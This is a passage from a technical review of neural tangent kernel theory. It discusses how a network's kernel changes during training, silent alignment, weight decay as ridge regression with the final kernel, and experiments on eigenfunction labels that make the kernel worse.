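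To measure how much the kernel changes during training, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, trained dense networks on small subsets of standard image datasets and recorded the relative growth of the kernel's trace between the start of training and the point of lowest test loss. In wide networks, this growth fell as about width to the power −0.8 with three layers and −0.7 with four. The effective rank, which estimates how many eigenvectors carry most of the kernel's weight, rose with width at first and then levelled off.

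In most cases the two changes began at about the same width, roughly 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this width as the largest that supports feature learning in their setup. But for the three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the effective rank levelled off at a much smaller width than the one where trace growth began to fall, so there was no single threshold.

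They compare these widths with those of language models, whose dense layers can have more than 14,000 units. That comparison doesn't show that language models are close to the kernel regime, since the experiments used little data and a different architecture. When they kept a small network fixed and enlarged its training set, the initial trace stayed the same, but the trace grew faster relative to the fall in training loss. More data thus changed the kernel more, which fits the finding that $K_m(500)$ keeps improving with $m$. Test loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 both when they added data and when they added width, even though the kernel changed differently, with its effective rank falling as they added data and rising as they added width.

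*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer, wide enough that the kernel theory might be expected to hold. The networks trained on about 670 simulated examples with 15 inputs each. The table gives the root mean squared prediction error, averaged over 50 trials. The NTK row covers three versions that treat biases and input scaling differently.

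| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.063–0.081 | 0.063–0.084 |
| Kernel of the untrained infinite-width network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The network's error was more than twice that of every NTK version. Adding a second layer reduced the network's error by about 7%, while the NTK errors barely changed or rose by up to 3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression doesn't hold well in practice.

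The size of the gap is weak evidence about real tasks, because the simulated data came from a random process defined by one of the NTKs. Regression with that kernel is then the best possible predictor, so no network could be expected to beat it. Natural datasets aren't constructed to favor a kernel in this way, and the network did better than its kernels on the dog and horse images once it had enough data.

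The experiment is also a weak test of the theory because it compares networks trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a low learning rate with exact kernel solutions, which correspond to infinite training time. Networks learn directions with small eigenvalues very slowly, so they could have large errors even if their kernels had stayed fixed. Their random initial outputs, which the kernel formula leaves out, would add some error too. Training the linearized model for the same number of steps would separate these effects from a real failure of the kernel approximation.

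The kernel of an untrained network predicts as well as the NTK. Liu and colleagues find this especially troubling because an untrained network has learned nothing, but regression with that kernel still uses the training labels. The regression gives the average prediction of infinitely wide networks in which only the last layer learns, so its accuracy doesn't contradict the theory.

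## Small initial weights, where the final kernel reproduces the trained network

Vyas and colleagues found that kernel regression with a network's final kernel has about the same test error as the network, but they compared only error rates. There is good reason to expect the individual predictions to differ, because the kernel that determined how the network's outputs changed was different at every moment of training, while kernel regression uses only the last one. The final kernel can reproduce the network's predictions only if the earlier kernels don't affect them.

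### Every kernel along the path contributes

Write $e(t) = y - f_t(X)$ for the errors on the training examples at time $t$. With the squared loss and very small steps, the output of the trained network at any input $x$ is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \int_0^\infty K_t(x,X)\,e(t)\,dt, \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -K_t(X,X)\,e(t).$$

If the kernel matrix keeps the same eigenvectors throughout training, the errors have a simple solution:

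$$e(t) = \exp\Big(-\int_0^t K_s(X,X)\,ds\Big)\,(y - f_0(X)).$$

If the eigenvectors change, the solution is generally an infinite series of nested integrals. If the kernel never changes, the formula reduces to ordinary kernel regression plus the offset.

The kernel at time $t$ contributes to the integral in proportion to its size and to the remaining error. A tiny kernel therefore adds little to the learned function, and so does a kernel that appears after the network has fitted its training data.

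Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rearranged this integral to look like a kernel method. The path kernel adds up the empirical NTK over the whole of training, and the trained network is a weighted sum of its values:

$$K_{\text{path}}(x,x') = \int K_t(x,x')\,dt, \qquad f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\,K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i).$$

For the squared loss, the coefficient $a_i(x)$ is the average error on example $i$ during training, weighted by $K_t(x,x_i)$. The result holds for any architecture trained with very small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends it to learning rates that vary during training, which adds only a weight inside the integral.

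However, the coefficients $a_i(x)$ depend on the test input $x$, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. An ordinary kernel method computes one coefficient per training example and uses them for every new input. With the path kernel, each new input needs its own coefficients, and computing them requires going back over the whole training run. The equation also rules out very little, because if the coefficients may depend on $x$, any function can be written this way with almost any kernel, for example with $a_1(x) = f(x)/K(x,x_1)$ and all other coefficients zero.

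Domingos also argued that the theorem casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations, because the features they use are gradients of a predefined function. But training selects the weights at which these gradients are taken, so the path kernel is itself learned from the data.

If training only rescales the kernel, so that $K_t(x,x') = g(t)\,K(x,x')$, then $K(x,x_i)$ cancels from the weighted average and $a_i$ is the same for every $x$. The path kernel is then an ordinary kernel, proportional to the final one.

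### A kernel that changes shape only while it is small

A kernel that changes only in size can't learn anything about the task. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) showed that the final kernel can reproduce the trained network even if the kernel changes shape during training, as long as it does so while it is still tiny.

Suppose that the kernel has overall size $\varepsilon$ until some time $\tau$, and may change shape freely during that period. After $\tau$ it equals $g(t)K_\infty$, where $g$ rises to 1. In the first period the training errors can change only by an amount of order $\varepsilon\tau$, so the network has learned almost nothing. In the second period the eigenvectors are fixed, and the integral has an exact value. With $h(t) = \int_\tau^t g(s)\,ds$,

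$$\int_\tau^\infty g(t)\,K_\infty(x,X)\,e^{-h(t)K_\infty(X,X)}\,dt = K_\infty(x,X)\,K_\infty(X,X)^{-1}.$$

The trained network is therefore

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K_\infty(x,X)\,K_\infty(X,X)^{-1}(y - f_0(X)) + O(\varepsilon\tau),$$

which is regression with the final kernel. In a linear network with $L$ layers of weights and initial weights of scale $\sigma$, both $\varepsilon\tau$ and the starting output $f_0$ are of order $\sigma^L$. Small initial weights therefore make both negligible, and the offset that complicates so many other comparisons hardly matters.

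Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the kernel aligns with the labels before the loss falls noticeably. The theorem concerns individual predictions but does not establish whether they are accurate.

### The two phases in a linear network

To show that gradient descent can produce such a kernel, Atanasov and colleagues worked through a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = a^\top W x$. The target is $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a unit vector and $s$ is the strength of the signal. The inputs are whitened, which means rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction. The loss is half the mean squared error. The gradients give the kernel

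$$K(x,x') = x^\top\big(W^\top W + |a|^2 I\big)x'.$$

The second term treats all directions alike, so any preference for the target direction must come from $W^\top W$.

While the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the error is close to the whole target. The equations of motion are then approximately

$$\frac{da}{dt} = s\,W\beta, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = s\,a\,\beta^\top.$$

Multiplying the second equation by $\beta$ gives $d(W\beta)/dt = s\,a$, so $a$ and $W\beta$ drive each other's growth. Their sum grows as $e^{st}$ and their difference shrinks as $e^{-st}$, so they soon become nearly equal. The other directions of $W$ barely move. Once the growing part dominates, $W \approx a\beta^\top$ and

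$$K(x,x') \approx |a|^2\big[x\cdot x' + (\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')\big].$$

The kernel has gained a term along the target direction. This term becomes larger than the random kernel after a time of order $1/s$, however small the initial weights are, because $\sigma$ multiplies both.

The second phase only changes the scale. Gradient descent conserves the matrix $aa^\top - WW^\top$, which is small at the start, and this keeps $W$ close to $a\beta^\top$. The only quantity left to grow is $u^2 = |a|^2$, which is also the network's coefficient on $\beta\cdot x$. It follows an S-shaped curve:

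$$\frac{d(u^2)}{dt} = 2u^2(s - u^2), \qquad u^2(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0^2}.$$

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the loss falls at around $t = (1/s)\log(s/\sigma^2)$. With $s = 1$, this is about 4.6 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 9.2 for $\sigma = 0.01$. These times are rather late, since their formula for $u^2$ with $u_0^2 = \sigma^2$ puts the output halfway to the target at 2.3 and 4.6. Both the estimated time and the halfway time grow with $\log(1/\sigma)$, so smaller initial weights delay the fitting but not the alignment.

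The table gives approximate solutions for $s = 1$, assuming many input dimensions and a hidden layer three times as wide as the input, so $u_0^2 = \sigma^2$. "Kernel ratio" is the kernel's value for a unit input along $\beta$ divided by its value for a unit input perpendicular to $\beta$.

| Time | Kernel ratio, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Target learned, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Kernel ratio, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Target learned, $\sigma = 0.01$ |
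|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.56 | 7% | 1.58 | 0.07% |
| 2.3 | 1.92 | 50% | 1.96 | 1% |
| 4.6 | 1.96 | 99% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 9.2 | 1.96 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the kernel has nearly its final shape by the time the network has learned 1% of the target. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the kernel is still changing shape while the network learns the target, so the alignment is only partly silent.

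The linear network illustrates the timing well, but it is a poor test of whether the final kernel reproduces the trained network. Atanasov and colleagues show in an appendix that regression with any kernel of the form $x^\top(A\beta\beta^\top + I)x'$ gives the same function here for every $A \ge 0$. Stretching the kernel along $\beta$ lowers the kernel norm of the solution $s\beta$, but that solution already had the smallest norm of any function that fits the data. The plain kernel $x\cdot x'$ would therefore reproduce the trained network just as well as the final one, so the claim needs testing on nonlinear networks.

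Extra outputs and extra layers make the separation harder. With several outputs, the target has several directions of different strengths, and the weakest must align before the network fits the strongest. This requires $1/s_{\min}$ to be much smaller than $(1/s_{\max})\log(s_{\max}/u_0^2)$. If the strengths differ by a factor of 10, the logarithm must be well above 10, so $u_0^2$ must be far below $0.00005\,s_{\max}$.

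In linear networks with three or more layers, the alignment time and the fitting time both grow as $\sigma^{-(L-2)}$, so smaller initial weights no longer make alignment earlier relative to fitting. Alignment still came first in simulations. Depth also strengthens the final preference, since the kernel ratio ends near $L$ instead of 2.

### Whitened images and ordinary ones

The argument is less complete for nonlinear networks. In a homogeneous network of order $L$, the kind that Lyu and Li's margin theorem covers, the relative change in the gradients is at first faster than that in the loss by a factor of order $\sigma^{-L}$. Small initial weights therefore make the kernel move early, but they don't guarantee that it will have finished changing shape by the time the loss falls. Atanasov and colleagues checked experimentally whether it has.

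In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of 0s and 1s, the alignment between the kernel and the labels settled at around $t = 50$, while the loss and the overall size of the kernel began to change only at around $t = 300$. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs on test images, and regression with the initial kernel did not. The same held for a network with 100 hidden units and $\sigma = 0.1$ trained on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The outputs of deeper ReLU networks, trained on 3,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images and tested on 7,000, also matched regression with their final kernels.

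The most realistic architecture Atanasov and colleagues tested was a Wide-ResNet with eight trainable layers, trained with Adam on only 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images. The kernel started growing only after its alignment had settled, and the kernel's predictions correlated strongly with the network's. However, the first convolutional layer had an initial weight scale of 6, compared with 0.3 in the intermediate blocks, because small weights in that layer made training less stable and the alignment worse. Under Adam, the kernel that drives training also weights each parameter's gradient by that parameter's step size. Atanasov and colleagues could not compute this kernel with their software and used the ordinary one, which makes the good match somewhat surprising.

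These experiments directly test whether the final kernel reproduces the network, because they compare outputs on individual test images. But whitening changes the data drastically. Natural images vary far more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others, and whitening removes this difference. With 1,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, full whitening also makes the training images orthogonal to one another ($x\cdot x' = 0$ for every pair).

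Without whitening, the linear network's kernel first turns toward the wrong direction. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, the early gradient points along $\Sigma\beta$ instead of $\beta$, because high-variance directions dominate the updates. For example, if two inputs have variances 4 and 1 and the target weights them equally, the kernel first turns toward $(4,1)$, which is 31 degrees away from the target direction $(1,1)$. It has to turn toward $(1,1)$ later for the network to fit the target, and it does this while the loss is falling, when the kernel is no longer small.

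Atanasov and colleagues then varied how much they whitened the data by raising the variance in each direction to a power $p$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means full whitening and 1 leaves the images unchanged. At $p = 0.5$, a variance ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for each of several values of $p$. When the data was almost fully whitened, the alignment settled quickly and the final kernel closely matched the network. When the variances were more uneven, the loss fell in several stages while the alignment kept changing, and the final kernel matched the network less closely. Even then, it predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial kernel did.

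So on ordinary images the final kernel approximates the network, and how closely it does so depends on how much the kernel changed direction while there was still error to remove. This was also true of the Wide-ResNet. On 100 unwhitened images, its loss fell substantially before the alignment was complete, and the kernel's predictions correlated less strongly with the network's.

### How the kernel changes in ordinary training

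Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, measured the kernel's shape in larger networks trained in the usual way. Their main example is VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. At each checkpoint they computed the full kernel over all ten classes twice, once for 100 training images and once for 100 test images. Each kernel is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

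By the time the network classified all its training images correctly, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones. Baratin and colleagues summarized this with the effective rank $\exp(-\sum_j \mu_j\log\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total. The effective rank is 1,000 if all eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Early in training it dropped to less than 10% of its starting value, and the top 40 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of the total.

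The leading directions were also relevant to the task. Baratin and colleagues measured this with centered kernel-target alignment, which subtracts the average features first and so ignores any constant added to all entries of the kernel. The alignment rose during training and exceeded 0.5 for the parts of the kernel that come from several intermediate layers. It was lower for the very top layers, and they have no explanation for this. In a small example with points in a square, labelled by whether they lie inside a disk, the kernel's top eigenfunctions came to show the disk's circular boundary.

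When Baratin and colleagues gave some training images random labels, the kernel aligned more closely with the correct test labels than with the partly random training labels. In the noisiest runs, the kernel's effective rank stayed low while test accuracy was improving and rose again when the network began to overfit. In another experiment, they added 1,000 difficult examples to 10,000 MNIST digits, using either digits with random labels or images of Japanese characters. In both cases, alignment with the ordinary digits rose faster and further than alignment with the difficult examples. Alignment with the Japanese characters also increased later in training.

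Silent alignment is therefore unlikely to describe ordinary training well. The kernel aligns with different parts of the task at different times, and its alignment keeps rising while the network fits the data. The experiments also used cross-entropy loss, which the theorem doesn't cover. Baratin and colleagues did not compare the final kernel's predictions with the network's, so their measurements don't show how large the mismatch is.

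They interpret the alignment as a form of regularization, since a kernel concentrated in a few directions makes patterns in other directions slow to learn. To illustrate this, they built a linear model that rescales its features during training, stretching those along which the remaining error is large. On a regression problem with one useful feature and ten noisy ones, it had lower test error than a linear model trained with ordinary gradient descent. The stretching is built into the algorithm, so the experiment shows that alignment can help but not that it explains why deep networks generalize.

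### Why the kernel turns toward the labels

In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) trained a ReLU network with 500 units per hidden layer to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and compared its learning speed with that of training under its frozen initial kernel. The network learned faster. Part of the reason could be that its kernel grows, so they also scaled the frozen kernel up to the size of the final one. The network was still faster, which means that the change in the kernel's shape speeds up learning.

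They then asked what a kernel would look like if its features changed specifically to reduce the training loss as fast as possible. Let $K = \Psi^\top\Psi$, where the columns of $\Psi$ are the features of the training examples, and let $\gamma$ control how fast the features may change. Gradient descent on the loss after the next step leads to

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta K e, \qquad \frac{d\Psi}{dt} = \gamma\eta\,\Psi\, e e^\top.$$

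These equations conserve the matrix $K + \gamma\, e e^\top$, so whatever the error term loses, the kernel gains. If the output starts at zero, then $e = y$ at the start and $e = 0$ at the end, and the final kernel is

$$K_\infty = K_0 + \gamma\, y y^\top.$$

The kernel ends up with an extra component proportional to the perfectly aligned kernel $yy^\top$. Real networks don't optimize their features for speed in this way, but deep linear networks with small initial weights end up with a kernel of the same form, proportional to $K_0 + H\,yy^\top$, where $H$ is the number of hidden layers. This predicts stronger alignment in deeper networks, which Shan and Bordelon confirmed for ReLU networks on MNIST. Baratin and colleagues also saw alignment increase with depth.

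For a two-layer ReLU network, Shan and Bordelon split the kernel into a part from the last layer's weights and a part from the first layer's. They assumed that each hidden unit stays switched on or off for the same inputs during training. Under this assumption, the last-layer part grows about $P/2$ times faster in the direction of the labels than in an average direction early in training, where $P$ is the number of training examples. The first-layer part grows equally in all directions. Simulations matched both predictions.

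That calculation and those simulations used random points on a sphere as inputs, with random binary labels. The kernel aligned with the labels even though nothing learned from them could generalize to new examples. High alignment on the training set is therefore weak evidence of good test accuracy, and Shan and Bordelon list the lack of test-set analysis among the limits of their work. Studies of networks trained for a single gradient step find a related effect. According to *Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model* (2025), that step often adds one dominant direction to the features, aligned with the target function.

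When a network has several outputs, alignment can differ between them. Shan and Bordelon found that in a ten-class MNIST network, the kernel for each output aligned more with that output's own class than the other outputs' kernels did. They found the same specialization in a convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They also proved, under a mild symmetry assumption, that linear networks can't develop specialization. In their ReLU model, specialization comes from the first-layer part of the kernel, which grows about twice as fast toward an output's own class as toward the others. The pNTK of Mohamadi and colleagues can't represent specialization, because it uses one kernel for all outputs. It was still slightly more accurate than the full kernel, so specialization may matter more for reproducing a network's predictions than for classifying well.

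### Weight decay instead of small weights

In silent alignment, the kernels from the start of training don't matter because they are tiny. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can also remove the influence of the start of training. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) used this effect of weight decay in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* to connect networks that learn features with regression on the final kernel.

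Their derivation needs a homogeneous network, here of order $\kappa$, so that $\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x) = \kappa f(x)$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ therefore adds a simple term to the equation for the output:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_i K_t(x,x_i)\,(y_i - f(x_i)) - \lambda\kappa f(x).$$

When training has settled, the left side is zero for every $x$. Solving first for the training outputs and then for the output at $x$ gives

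$$f(x) = K_\infty(x,X)\,\big[K_\infty(X,X) + \lambda\kappa I\big]^{-1} y.$$

This is ridge regression, a form of kernel regression that doesn't fit the labels exactly, with the network's own final kernel. The formula doesn't depend on the kernel's earlier values, however much the kernel changed during training. The algebra doesn't depend on the width either, so it also applies to a finite network that has fully converged.

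Lauditi and colleagues tested the formula on a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. With weight decay, regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's test outputs. Without weight decay, it did not, because the initial weights still influenced the trained function.

Training can take a long time to settle because the influence of the starting weights fades as $e^{-\lambda t}$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, which are typical for a small image network, this influence shrinks by a factor of $e$ about every 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. A standard run of 200 epochs with a falling learning rate may therefore stop before the formula becomes accurate.

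At infinite width, one can calculate the final kernel without training a network. Lauditi and colleagues use the maximal update parameterization, in which an infinitely wide network still learns features. They note that under the NTK parameterization, training a very wide network indefinitely with weight decay would shrink its features and outputs to zero. In their limit, each hidden layer behaves like a large population of independent neurons, and equations describe how the distribution of activations and gradients evolves. The final kernel is an average over that distribution.

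They derive a second kernel for training with both weight decay and random noise. Such training amounts to sampling weights from a Bayesian posterior, and the average prediction is that of ridge regression with a learned last-layer kernel instead of the NTK. In the linear version of this model with whitened data, the layer kernels again change only along $yy^\top$, and the change grows exponentially from layer to layer.

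In telling airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, both learned kernels had lower test loss than the fixed infinite-width kernels once there was enough data. In a small range of training set sizes, the fixed kernels did better because learning features from so few images led to overfitting. The predicted losses closely matched those of finite networks. Solving the equations for the first kernel takes a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of examples times the cube of the number of time steps.

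The ridge formula is linear in the labels only if $K_\infty$ is held fixed, and $K_\infty$ itself depends on the labels used in training. Adding training examples also changes $K_\infty$, so the formula has the same limitation as the trained kernels of Vyas and colleagues in explaining how error falls with more data.

The kernel's dependence on the labels also complicates the usual justification for weight decay. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in the lazy regime, penalizing the distance from the starting weights is the same as penalizing the change in the network's output, measured in the fixed kernel's norm. When the kernel changes during training, no such norm is fixed in advance, and the paper concludes that the feature-learning regime lacks comparable tools.

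*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* instead derives bounds on test error from the gradients at the trained weights, without assuming infinite width or a fixed kernel. The bounds depend on whether a few directions capture most of the variation in these gradients. Baratin and colleagues measured this kind of concentration in VGG19. Lauditi and colleagues write that there is still no complete theory of when and why a trained network matches its final kernel.

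## Labels on which early training makes the kernel worse

In most of the experiments so far, the labels described something people can recognize in an image, and training usually improved the kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, replaced the labels on CIFAR-10 images with new two-class labels. On some of these labels, a few epochs of training made the kernel much worse.

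### Eigenfunctions and the norm of a target

The new labels came from the initial kernel itself. A kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_j$ are the functions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K_0(x,x')\,\phi_j(x')\big] = \lambda_j\,\phi_j(x),$$

where the average is over the data. In words, the value of $\phi_j$ at one image is proportional to the average of its values at all images, weighted by their similarity to that image. The kernel is the sum of $\lambda_j\phi_j(x)\phi_j(x')$ over all $j$, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, so a high index $j$ means a small eigenvalue.

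Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues approximated the eigenfunctions by the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the test images, and labelled each image with the sign of $\phi_j(x)$. Taking the sign changes the target, so the label vector and the original eigenvector have a normalized inner product of about 0.78. About 61% of the labels' squared length therefore lies along $\phi_j$, and the rest is spread over other eigenvectors.

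The kernel norm measures how hard a target $f$ is for a kernel method:

$$\|f\|_K^2 = \sum_j \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi_j(x)f(x)]\big)^2.$$

The norm $\|f\|_K$ is small if $f$ lies mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. A standard bound limits the gap between a regularized kernel method's training and test errors to at most order $\sqrt{\|f\|_K^2\,\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)]/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The bound applies to the linearized network, not the full one.

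The small eigenvalues dominate this sum and are difficult to estimate, so the paper uses alignment as a substitute. Here alignment means $\alpha(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}[f(x)K(x,x')f(x')]$, which is kernel-target alignment without the normalization. A lemma connects the two:

$$\|f\|_K^2 \ge \frac{\|f\|_2^4}{\alpha(f)}.$$

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sums $\sum_j c_j^2/\lambda_j$ and $\sum_j \lambda_j c_j^2$, where $c_j = \mathbb{E}_x[\phi_j(x)f(x)]$. For a single eigenfunction $\phi_j$, the two sides are equal because $\alpha(\phi_j) = \lambda_j$ and $\|\phi_j\|_K^2 = 1/\lambda_j$.

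The lemma proves only that low alignment forces a large norm, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe high alignment as a good proxy for a small norm. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and a target has 99% of its squared length along the first eigenfunction and 1% along the second. The target's alignment is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, but its squared norm is about 101, compared with 1 for the first eigenfunction alone.

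### Which tasks are hard

Three networks were trained on these labels for 100 epochs: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, LeNet, and ResNet18. Each network's linearization around its random starting weights was also trained.

Accuracy on unseen images fell as the index $j$ rose, for both the full networks and the linear models. The full networks also took more steps to fit the labels of later eigenfunctions, and their weights moved farther from their initial values. The initial kernel therefore predicts how these tasks rank in difficulty for the network. The same decline in accuracy appeared in experiments with Adam and in experiments with MNIST images.

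It also predicts the order for a very different family of tasks, in which the correct label depends on the input's component along one direction $u$ and everything else is noise. Convolutional networks learn some directions much more easily than others. For Gaussian inputs, the alignment of the linear target $u\cdot x$ with the initial kernel is

$$\alpha = \big\|\mathbb{E}_x[\nabla^2_{x,\theta}f(x)]\,u\big\|^2,$$

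so one can rank all directions by a singular value decomposition of a single matrix of mixed derivatives, before any training. With 10,000 training examples per direction, the convolutional networks did better on the directions that this calculation ranked higher.

The initial kernel does not predict the network's accuracy. On the single-direction tasks, the full networks were far more accurate than their linearizations, even though the directions came from the kernel. On the eigenfunction labels, the linearized networks were more accurate. On MNIST, LeNet's accuracy curve crossed that of its linearization near the 500th eigenfunction, so which model is more accurate can depend on the target even within one family of labels.

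The comparison on eigenfunction labels favours the linear model. By the defining equation above, the initial kernel can nearly reconstruct an eigenfunction's value at a new image from the eigenfunction's values at other images. Liu and colleagues' simulated data gave their kernels a similar advantage. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also chose the training settings only for the full networks' performance on an ordinary task, and they report accuracy after 100 epochs, so stopping earlier might have helped a network that overfits. But none of this explains why training would make the kernel worse.

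### The 400th eigenfunction

One experiment tested the kernel separately from the network by training three models on the labels $\mathrm{sign}(\phi_{400}(x))$: a ResNet18, its linearization at the starting weights, and a linear model that used the ResNet18's final kernel. The third model had no offset, so it could not start from the trained network's outputs.

The final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the network's. The two linear models differ mainly in their kernels, so the change in the kernel explains both the faster fitting and the lower accuracy.

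When they took kernels from successive epochs, test accuracy fell very rapidly over the first few. Fort and colleagues had used the same procedure on ordinary CIFAR labels and found a rapid improvement over a similar period. On CIFAR2, which groups the first five CIFAR-10 classes into one class and the last five into another, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that training greatly improved the kernel for some models. A few epochs are therefore enough to change a kernel's accuracy substantially, but the labels determine whether it gets better or worse.

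### One direction changes

They trained a LeNet on the 500th eigenfunction and measured the alignment of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions with the kernel before and after training. All the alignments grew because the gradients became larger overall. The alignment of the 500th grew far more than any other, while the relative alignments of the rest hardly changed. They found the same pattern when they trained on other eigenfunctions and when they used the fully connected network.

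On CIFAR2 the kernel also became more aligned with the training labels. The table gives the length of the label vector's projection onto the span of the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors, as a percentage of the vector's full length, on 12,000 training images. For random labels, the figure would be about 6.5%.

| Network | Initial kernel | Final kernel | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
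| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

ResNet18 has the lowest score at the start of training and the highest accuracy at the end. So this version of the measure does not predict which networks will be more accurate on a given task, even though the initial kernel can rank tasks for a single network.

A short calculation shows how the same change can help on one set of labels and hurt on another. Suppose training adds one feature $g$ to the initial kernel,

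$$K(x,x') = K_0(x,x') + \gamma\,g(x)\,g(x'),$$

and that $g$ equals the labels $y$ on the training examples. There the kernel matrix is $K_0 + \gamma yy^\top$, the final kernel in Shan and Bordelon's model of features that change to speed up learning. Kernel regression with $K$ on the training labels then predicts

$$f(x) = \frac{f_{\text{init}}(x) + \gamma s\,g(x)}{1 + \gamma s}, \qquad s = y^\top K_0(X,X)^{-1}y,$$

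where $f_{\text{init}}$ is the prediction of regression with the initial kernel. The new prediction is a weighted average of the initial kernel's prediction and the learned feature. If $g$ is more accurate than $f_{\text{init}}$ on unseen images, the kernel improves, and if $g$ is less accurate, the kernel gets worse. For large $\gamma s$ the kernel simply copies $g$, which would explain why the ResNet18's final kernel was about as accurate as the network.

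The alignment on the training examples depends on $\gamma$ but not on the values of $g$ at other images, so it is the same whether $g$ is a useful pattern or a memorized list of labels. Fitting gets faster in both cases. Shan and Bordelon show that in their model the training loss always falls at least as fast as it would under the fixed initial kernel, and they assume nothing about where the labels come from. Rising alignment on the training labels is thus evidence that fitting is faster, but not that the network will generalize better.

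The formula also suggests why the kernel gets worse so early. If the labels lie along an eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix with eigenvalue $\Lambda$, then $\gamma s = \gamma n/\Lambda$, and the learned feature outweighs the initial kernel once $\gamma n$ exceeds $\Lambda$. For a late eigenfunction, $\Lambda$ is small, so a slight change to the kernel is enough. Real training is more complicated, because the network doesn't match its labels in the first few epochs and the kernel gains more than one feature.

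Reusing the network's training labels to fit the kernel matters more here than it did with ordinary labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fitted the final kernel on the examples used to train the network, where $g$ already matches every label. On fresh examples, a memorized $g$ would often be wrong, and the fit would have to rely on the rest of the kernel, whose relative alignments had hardly changed. The trained kernel might then recover much of the initial kernel's accuracy. Vyas and colleagues found that fresh examples made little difference on dogs and horses, but their network had learned something that generalized to new images. No one seems to have tried fresh examples with eigenfunction labels.

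None of this explains why the network learns a poor $g$ on these labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute it to a bias in how the kernel changes during training, but leave the explanation to future work.

### Sample size on an ordinary task

On CIFAR2, the full networks were more accurate than their linearizations mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, the two were about equally accurate, and the full networks' weights stayed closer to their starting values. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a small training set is easy to fit by moving the weights only slightly, so the linear approximation remains good.

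Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. As the training set grew to roughly 10,000 images, the network's error fell at about the same rate as its NTK's, but not beyond that size. The network of Vyas and colleagues also outperformed the infinite-width NTK only with more data. It is unclear whether more data would also help the network on eigenfunction labels, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues varied the sample size only on CIFAR2.

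The linearization of ResNet18 keeps the batch normalization parameters fixed at their starting values, which in effect switches batch normalization off. This could explain some of the gap between the two ResNet18 models. LeNet and the fully connected network don't have this problem.

### How unusual are eigenfunction labels?

Ordinary labels are distributed very differently over a kernel's eigenvectors. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 for a five-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected one. Apart from the top few eigenvectors, the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, so if one eigenvalue was a tenth of another, the corresponding squared component was about a hundredth as large. The relationship held throughout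 training, even as the kernel changed.

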